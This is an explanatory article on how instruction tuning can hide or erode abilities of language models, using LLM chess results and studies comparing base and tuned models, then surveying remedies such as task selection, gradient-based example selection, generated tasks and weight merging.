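A discussion titled *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists four possible explanations:

- Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some model architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete with each other.

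The other model families in the test showed no similar gap between base and chat versions, which counts against the tuning explanation. Differences in chess data may explain why those families played badly. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, limited to those between players rated 1800 or higher. But this data doesn't explain why GPT-4 played so much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

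Carlini's tests make it unlikely that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, as some readers of Dynomight's post suspected. When White made a notoriously bad early king move, popular as a joke, the model, playing Black, copied it instead of exploiting it. The model also did about half as well on puzzles when the same position followed absurd moves. Those earlier moves would not affect an engine's play, but they may lead a text predictor to continue the game as weak players would.

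Dynomight eventually settled on the interface as the main explanation. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the explanation as being that presenting the game as a chat conversation makes the moves much worse. Careful prompting brought GPT-4o, a chat model, almost to the level of the text completer gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The most helpful changes were adding three solved examples and having the model repeat the whole game so far before giving its next move. Repeating the game puts an ordinary chess record directly before the answer, much as in the text completer's prompt.

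GPT-4o had already shown this ability six months before Dynomight's first test. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), it solved 50.1 per cent of 1,000 puzzles, while GPT-4 solved 19.5 per cent. Each prompt described the position on the board, so the model did not have to work it out from a list of moves.

### Illegal moves and bad moves

Prompting did not fully close the gap for the older chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports an experiment in which the model had to choose the next move from random points in real chess games. Among prompts that almost always produced a move in valid notation, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5 per cent to a little over 25 per cent. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the rate was 0.1 per cent with white and 0.25 per cent with black.

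However, with the best prompts, the chat model's legal moves were about as good as the text completer's, as judged by Stockfish. The chat model therefore seems to have kept much of its sense of a good move while losing reliability. Small error rates matter a great deal over a whole game. If each move has an independent 5 per cent chance of being illegal, the chance of 40 legal moves in a row is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

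At an error rate of 0.25 per cent, it is 0.90. The chat model would score very badly on a test that counts an illegal move as a loss, even if its other moves were just as strong.

The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model on its own better moves. It still made illegal moves more often than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and it still played worse when the prompt presented the game as alternating chat messages than when it gave all the moves in one block. This is evidence that the ability was lost, but the fine-tuning may have been too weak to bring out an ability that remained. Commenters suggested that OpenAI's service might adjust only a small set of added weights, or that the model needed more examples. The prompts also differed, since only the one for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had a header naming elite players.

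A commenter on Dynomight's post, however, interprets a public message from an OpenAI employee as meaning that 100 fine-tuning examples brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the text completer's level at chess. If that is right, the ability was nearly intact, because 100 examples are too few to teach a model chess from scratch. But this evidence is second-hand, and no published test supports it.

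None of these experiments compares an OpenAI base model with its own tuned version. Slatton and Willison both call gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a completion model, which makes it sound like a base model, but Carlini notes that it was instruction-tuned. It was the strongest player in the test, so it is evidence that instruction tuning can leave chess ability in place. The gap between it and the chat models could be due to the chat template, the preference tuning and reinforcement learning, the chess games in the tuning data, or a different base model. GPT-4o's recovery avoids part of this problem because it compares one model with itself, and it shows that most of the ability was unused rather than lost.

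### How current models play

Recent chess results still depend heavily on how the test is set up. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested over 50 models using a protocol that provided the list of legal moves on request. Only the most powerful reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, and OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached an Elo of 758. That is about 1,000 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating two years earlier, although o3 is a far more capable model in general. The two ratings come from different opponents and methods, so the difference isn't exact.

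The prompt mattered less in a more recent test. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave post-trained models 559 puzzles, each with a description of the board and a list of legal moves. They then ran up to six programs that automatically search for better instructions and examples. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved and the average length of the model's output for each move.

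| Model | Tokens per move | Simple prompt | Best optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 944 | 55.4 | not tested |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7 | no gain |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

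Optimised prompts produced a statistically significant gain in four of the eight models tested, including one not shown here, and the largest gain was 7.6 points. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the best prompting method for each model was chosen by its score on the test puzzles. With the simple prompt, the three models that wrote at length before moving scored higher than all those that answered at once. They may also be better models, so we can't tell from the table how much the writing helped.

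Prompting therefore uncovered no large hidden ability here. But the prompts never included the full record of a game, the form in which most chess appears in language models' training data. The best prompt for Flash Lite also lowered the scores of five of the seven other models tested with it, so one prompt's failure on a model is little evidence about whether another prompt would work.

Lesort and colleagues also had four of the models play short games against Stockfish at high strength, with at most ten moves each. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 3 illegal attempts in 300 and was never checkmated, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was checkmated in 9 of 30 games. Optimising the prompts did not clearly improve play. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost, so the strongest current models may play better. In December 2025, the best model scored below 40 per cent on 100 newly generated positions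 in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025). Five human players tried a sample of these positions, and the best two each scored 75 per cent.

### Tuned models against base models with examples

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (January 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it starts from known base models. The researchers instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral base models on 20,000 examples from 37 of FLAN's datasets, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They then compared each tuned model, tested zero-shot, with its base model given solved examples. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged over three tuning runs. Scores are accuracy, except for Gigaword, where they measure word overlap with a reference summary.

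| Task | Task type in the mixture? | Guessing | Base, zero-shot | Base, with examples | Tuned, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | Yes | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Yes | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | Yes | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| Gigaword (summarising) | No | | 0.4 | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | No | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
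| GSM8K (school mathematics) | No | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | No | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

Across all 21 tasks, the tuned model's scores have a rank correlation of about 0.68 with those of the base model given examples. Mixing tasks with different measures and numbers of options could account for part of this, but the correlation is almost the same, at 0.67, for the 15 tasks with fixed options after subtracting the score for guessing. The study also reports significant correlations for the other models, and its claim that pretraining sets the limit is based on such correlations.

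The result depends strongly on which types of task were in the tuning data. The tuned model did better on 12 of the 14 tasks whose type was included, while the base model, given solved examples, did better on all seven whose type was not. This fits the view that tuning mainly gives access to existing abilities, with extra skill on the types of task it covers. However, the tuned model never received solved examples, so its seven losses could mean that it had become worse at these tasks or just that examples are more informative than an instruction.

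Another experiment separates understanding a task from solving it. The researchers tuned a second version of each model to write two solved examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.7 to 52.0 per cent, about as high as the tuned model's. The tuned model could evidently identify the type of task, and the base model could do the rest. Because 0.7 per cent is far below what guessing would score, much of this gain may come from showing the base model how to format an answer.

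Format also produced the largest apparent loss of ability in the study. The ordinary tuned version of Mistral scored 1.9 per cent on GSM8K, while its base model scored 62.3 per cent when given examples. But a version trained to write examples before answering scored 53.3 per cent. The ordinary version tended to add irrelevant text after its answer, or to print every option with a tick or a cross beside it, so the scoring program could not tell which option it had chosen.

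### Does tuning only give access?

Some of the study's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a tuned model can do no better than its base model does with examples. When the researchers left all entailment datasets out of the mixture, the tuned Llama 2 still scored 66.3 per cent on the entailment dataset QNLI, compared with 51.5 for its base model with examples. On MNLI, another entailment dataset, the scores were 51.2 and 41.5. The smaller Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Either tuning on other tasks taught the models something useful for entailment, or a few examples failed to bring out everything the base models could do. A correlation across tasks can't distinguish between these explanations.

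Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models only on records of human chess games, tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. This isn't instruction tuning on a broad mixture of tasks, but it bears on whether later training can add abilities. Models that predicted human games better after pretraining tended to score higher on puzzles after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, suggesting that pretraining matters a great deal in this setting.

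If reinforcement learning only made the model more confident in its existing preferences, the new probability of each move $a$ in position $s$ would be a power of the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The formula never changes the order of the moves, so the fourth most likely move would stay fourth, but it fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly made correct moves that the model already preferred more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely instead.

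The difference between an unused move and an absent one is a matter of degree. If such a move has a probability of 4 per cent, it would appear at least once in 16 independent attempts about 48 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.96^{16}$), but it would rarely be the model's answer to a single question. Similarly, if post-training strengthens a wrong answer, a correct one can become too rare to appear in ordinary use without disappearing from the model.

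### Which tasks fit which account

Failure to use an ability explains GPT-4o's weak chess better than loss of the ability does, since examples and a repeated game record restored most of its performance. The same explanation fits school mathematics, where solved examples raised a tuned Llama 3's score from 58 to 92 per cent. It probably also fits relation extraction, because recasting the task as multiple-choice questions raised Flan-T5's scores, though nobody has shown that tuning had lowered them.

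A change in the weights is more likely when the task is predicting people's moves in multi-round games, because the base models predicted better than the tuned ones even when both received the same prompt format. A lost ability could also explain why the T5 model adapted less readily to new tasks after instruction tuning, although that result measures how fast the model learns from a little data, not whether it has lost a particular skill.

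Random sampling doesn't fit either account well. GPT-4o kept its knowledge of a distribution, since it could write it out accurately, but it could not draw single answers from it. For clinical calculation, the evidence doesn't yet favour either account, because nobody has compared base and tuned models when both are given the formula.

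## How can negative transfer be reduced?

A better prompt can recover an ability that a tuned model has but does not use. If tuning changed the weights for the worse, or gave the model too little practice at the target type of task, the solution has to involve changing the training data or the weights. Researchers have tried selecting tuning data to suit the target task, generating new tuning tasks from text in the specialised field, and separating or blending weights.

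### Choosing tasks by their instructions

If some tasks in a mixture do harm, a smaller mixture without them should work better. The difficulty is knowing which tasks to leave out. In *Instruction Matters*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2024) compare only the instructions, so they need no examples of the target task. An encoder $E$ turns each instruction into a vector, and the similarity of instructions $I$ and $I'$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

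$$\text{score}(I, I') = \cos\big(E(I), E(I')\big)$$

For each target task, they tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the five highest-scoring of T0's 35 training datasets, with 50,000 examples from each. They also tried first training the encoder on instructions from T0's collection, so that pairs of instructions for the same dataset score close to 1 and pairs for different types of task score close to 0. All the models in the table had only supervised tuning.

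| Tuned on | Average accuracy on 11 unseen datasets |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 41.6 |
| Five random datasets | 43.9 |
| All 35 datasets (T0-3B) | 50.9 |
| Five chosen with an ordinary encoder | 55.7 |
| Five chosen with the trained encoder | 58.0 |

The best selection beat the full mixture on 10 of the 11 datasets. However, selection requires a new model for each target, whereas T0-3B is a single model for all 11. Average scores rose up to five datasets and then fell, but these scores were measured on the test tasks themselves. If they guided the choice of five, the result slightly overstates the benefit of selection. Lee and colleagues tested only 3-billion-parameter T5 models and note that larger models may suffer less from irrelevant tasks.

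The method also depends on instructions that describe their datasets well. T0's collection includes reversed prompts, such as those that ask for a document based on its summary. When these prompts stayed in the training data, the encoder selected irrelevant tasks for StoryCloze, and accuracy on StoryCloze was 48 per cent instead of 96.

Siboni and Rostami found that selecting tasks by similarity to the target can also let in harmful ones. They instead tuned a model on a series of task mixtures, estimated how much each task type raised or lowered the target score, and kept only those that raised it. On multi-hop questions and critiques from the motor-control papers, this scored 3 to 16 points higher than selection by similarity.

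About 24 tuning runs were enough to select a mixture, which took 22 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. A mixture selected with that model also beat the full mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen3 models. On other tasks, models tuned on the selected mixtures scored on average 2.4 points lower than those tuned on the full one, so this method suits someone who cares mostly about one task.

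### Choosing examples by their gradients

Some examples in a dataset may help while others do not, so *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) scores each example separately. It uses the same algebra that describes forgetting, in which a training step on one example lowers the loss on another if their gradients point in similar directions.

1. Tune the base model with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of the data, and save a copy after each of four passes.
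2. For each copy, compute the weight change that every candidate example would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute and compress the gradient of the loss on a few solved examples of the target task.
4. Score each candidate by how well its weight change agrees with the target's gradient, and train on the top 5 per cent.

For a candidate $z$ and a target example $z'$, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\ \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

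where $\theta_i$ denotes the weights after pass $i$, $\bar{\eta}_i$ the average learning rate in that pass, $\ell$ the loss, and $\Gamma$ the direction in which the optimiser would move the weights. The cosine ignores the size of the gradients. Without it, the method would favour examples with short answers, which tend to have larger gradients.

The table shows results for a pool of about 270,000 examples. TyDiQA consists of questions about passages in nine languages, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench.

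| Base model | Test | All the data | Random 5% | Chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
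| Mistral 7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

The chosen examples beat random ones in all nine comparisons and beat the full data in five, once by only 0.3 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that the full data include irrelevant or harmful examples. The results don't include the base models' scores, so they can't show whether training on the full data made any model worse. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

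A later retest of LESS was less favourable. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with simpler methods on five target tasks, choosing 500 to 10,000 examples from pools of about 200,000. With Llama 2 7B and the main pool, LESS did best on three of the five tasks. When more examples were chosen, random selection often did as well as the other methods, and the ranking of methods changed with a different pool.

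On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the untuned Qwen3 4B base model beat the tuned versions. Supervised tuning alone caused this negative transfer, and selecting the training examples did not prevent it. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues suggest that the pool of training examples may have contained too few useful ones, or that the test questions may have leaked into pretraining. They criticise earlier studies for often leaving out the untuned model, which is needed to detect such a loss.

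Training on selected examples reduces computation more reliably than it improves scores over training on the full mixture. *CLIVO* (2026), which learns how to divide the budget among clusters of examples, kept 97.2 per cent of the full-data score on four targets with 1.25 per cent of the data.

### Generating tasks from unlabelled text

Task selection can use only existing tasks, and many specialised fields have plenty of documents but few tasks with answers. In *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Bonito to turn documents into tasks.

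Bonito is a version of the Mistral 7B base model trained on 1.65 million examples rearranged from 38 existing datasets and covering 16 task types. Each example gives the model a passage and a task type, such as yes-or-no questions, and trains it to write both the question and the answer, whereas an ordinary tuning example gives it a passage and a question and trains it to answer.

To adapt another model, a user gives Bonito unlabelled passages from the field and a task type, then tunes the other model on the examples Bonito generates. For example, Bonito might use a lease that requires 60 days' notice to generate the question "Does this imply that the tenant can leave tomorrow without notice?" with the answer "no".

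The table compares this with further training on the same passages as raw text. It shows average F1 on seven datasets, whose sources include medical abstracts, contracts and privacy policies.

| Starting model | No further training | Raw text | Generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 27.6 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 23.4 | 28.1 | 59.7 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned by its developer | 36.1 | 38.7 | 66.6 |
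| Mistral 7B, tuned on T0's mixture | 52.8 | 52.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned on T0's mixture | 42.4 | 38.2 | 63.1 |

Training on generated tasks raised the three instruction-tuned models' scores by 22.1 points on average, while training on raw text lowered them by 0.8. Raw text did help both base models.

Training on raw text raised the average score of the developer's tuned Mistral, an apparent exception, but lowered its scores on four of the seven datasets, by up to 13 points. The gains came from the three datasets where the model has to copy an answer out of a passage. It had typically given chatty replies to these questions, which score badly on word overlap. Training on raw text may have helped by weakening this chat habit, which could also explain the losses.

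Training on raw text can undo instruction tuning because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token of a document. Ordinary documents rarely contain an instruction followed by its answer, so the model can lose the ability to follow instructions without increasing this loss. Nayak, Nan and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting. This is consistent with the gains for both base models, which had no instruction tuning to forget. Mueller and colleagues improved a T5 model by alternating web text with instruction examples, so the harm probably comes from training on raw text alone after tuning has finished.

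Most of Bonito's benefit seems to come from training on the target's type of task, not from the field's text. In a control experiment, the researchers tuned two Mistral models on public datasets of that task type, then on tasks Bonito generated from the field's text. The generated tasks added between 0 and 2.5 points. The developer's tuned version of Mistral scored 70.0 with the public datasets alone and 66.6 with Bonito's tasks alone. If public datasets exist for the right type of task, they may therefore work as well as Bonito's tasks.

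Bonito may not be able to help with rarer task types, because it was trained to write only 16. Its answers are also imperfect. GPT-4o agreed with 71 to 76 per cent of them in samples from three datasets.

Researchers who generate tasks still need to choose among them. Siboni and Rostami also used generated tasks. In their experiments, tuning Qwen3-32B on all the task types except critiques raised its accuracy on critiques only from 7 to 8 per cent, while tuning it on a selected mixture raised that accuracy to 16 per cent.

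### Separating and blending weights

Tasks can interfere with each other when they share weights, and a mixture-of-experts model reduces this sharing. Its layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Conflicting tasks could therefore use different experts, although ordinary training does not guarantee this. To test whether the design reduces negative transfer, researchers would tune a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one on the same task mixture, then compare each with its own base model.

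The forecasting results of Williams and colleagues give only a hint that a mixture-of-experts design reduces negative transfer. Post-training did less harm to Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, than to Llama-3-70B, a dense model. But the two models also had different developers and training data, so the design may not have caused the difference.

Merging is easier to try because it needs no training. It combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, most simply by taking a weighted average. Jang, Kim and Lee did this by scaling the weight change between a base model and its tuned version.

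Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended the weights of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with those of their developers' tuned versions, so their results concern post-training as a whole. They mostly blended along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

Post-training lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 42.4 to 39.8 for Gemma 12B and from 49.4 to 47.8 for Gemma 27B. The best blends beat the tuned models by more than four points, so they also beat the base models. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the base model scored 31.5, the tuned model 29.1 and a blend 33.0. The blend's calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model.

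Blending also helped predict the spread of human answers. On SimBench, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned model. Spectrum Tuning also restores lost variety, but it requires further training.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the best blend for each test appears to have been chosen by its score on that same test. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier report that an even blend works well across their tests, so users can start there without searching for the best ratio. Merging requires the weights of both models, and toxicity increased as the base model's share of the blend grew.

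An instruction-tuned model can also be merged with a specialist model. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) merged Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with a version of the base model that had been further pretrained on clinical text. The table shows average accuracy on medical questions and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

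| Model | Medical questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical model | 69.0 | 22.4 |
| Meta's tuned model | 68.5 | 52.5 |
| Blend with 40% tuned weights | 70.4 | not reported |
| Blend with 70% tuned weights | 69.7 | 51.7 |

The 70 per cent blend followed instructions almost as well as Meta's model and did slightly better on medical questions. Producing nine blends took 40 minutes, while tuning the clinical model on medical instructions took over 18 hours.

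This is weaker evidence about forgetting than the paper's title suggests. The clinical model was trained from a base model, so it had no instruction tuning to forget, and merging gave it a new ability. The clinical model also scored only half a point higher than Meta's model on medical questions, so there was little specialist advantage to preserve.

*NatureLM-audio*, a model for animal sounds, is a clearer case of forgetting. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's tuned Llama with LoRA, and it lost the ability to follow instructions. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) used merging to recover it. If $W$ stands for the original weights and $AB$ for the product of LoRA's added matrices, blending the two models amounts to shrinking that product:

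$$(1 - \alpha)\,W + \alpha\,(W + AB) = W + \alpha AB$$

Someone who has fine-tuned a model with LoRA can therefore try a range of blends by changing one number.

Merging models to recover lost skills is common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging, according to *Model Merging* (2026). Merging several specialist models can also create new interference. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) proposes training each specialist a little more before the merge, so that it keeps its predictions on its own task but matches the original pretrained model on the other specialists' tasks. This requires example inputs from every task, but no answers.

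### A procedure for a new specialised task

Someone with a specialised task can use the following procedure to find out whether tuning hurts and which remedy to try.

1. **Collect questions with checked answers.** Use 50 to 100 of them to choose prompts, and keep the rest for the final test.
2. **Choose the models.** Compare the tuned model with its own base model, and include versions from between the training stages if the developer has released them.
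3. **Try the same range of prompts on each model.** Include a plain instruction, the instruction with three to five solved examples, and the task recast in a common format such as multiple choice. If the task needs a formula or special rules, test with and without them in the prompt. Use the chat template for the tuned model, and also try it with plain text.
4. **Score both models in the same way.** Use the same number of attempts and the same method of extracting answers, and read a sample of the answers marked wrong. If the task calls for a distribution, measure calibration or distance from the target as well as accuracy.
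5. **Compare the models question by question.** Let $d$ be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and $g$ the gap in accuracy that would matter. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, the test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{8d}{g^2}$$

questions. If $d$ is 0.3, that means about 240 questions for a gap of 10 points, 960 for 5 points and 6,000 for 2 points. Siboni and Rostami had 14,618 test items for their main set of papers but could not settle most of the effects on a second set with 1,464 items, split among several task types.

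The result suggests what to try first:

| Result | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Solved examples or another format close the gap | Keep the tuned model and change the prompt |
| The gap closes when the prompt includes the formula or rules | Supply them in every prompt |
| The base model wins with every prompt tried | Merge the two models, starting with an even blend |
| Accuracy is similar, but the tuned model is overconfident or repetitive | Merge with the base model, or use Spectrum Tuning |
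| Both models do badly, and public datasets of the same task type exist | Tune on a small selection of them |
| Both models do badly, and only unlabelled text is available | Generate tasks of the right type from it |
| A model tuned on fewer tasks beats one tuned on more | Find the harmful tasks with a series of short tuning runs |
| A specialist no longer follows instructions | Merge it with the tuned model it came from, or shrink its LoRA weights |

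After any change to the weights, the test should be repeated on questions that were not used to choose the remedy. If the remedy involved selecting data, the resulting model should also be compared with the untuned model and with one tuned on a random selection of the same size. Improving one task can make the model worse at others, so the other tasks it has to do should be tested too, along with its safety if people will use it directly.
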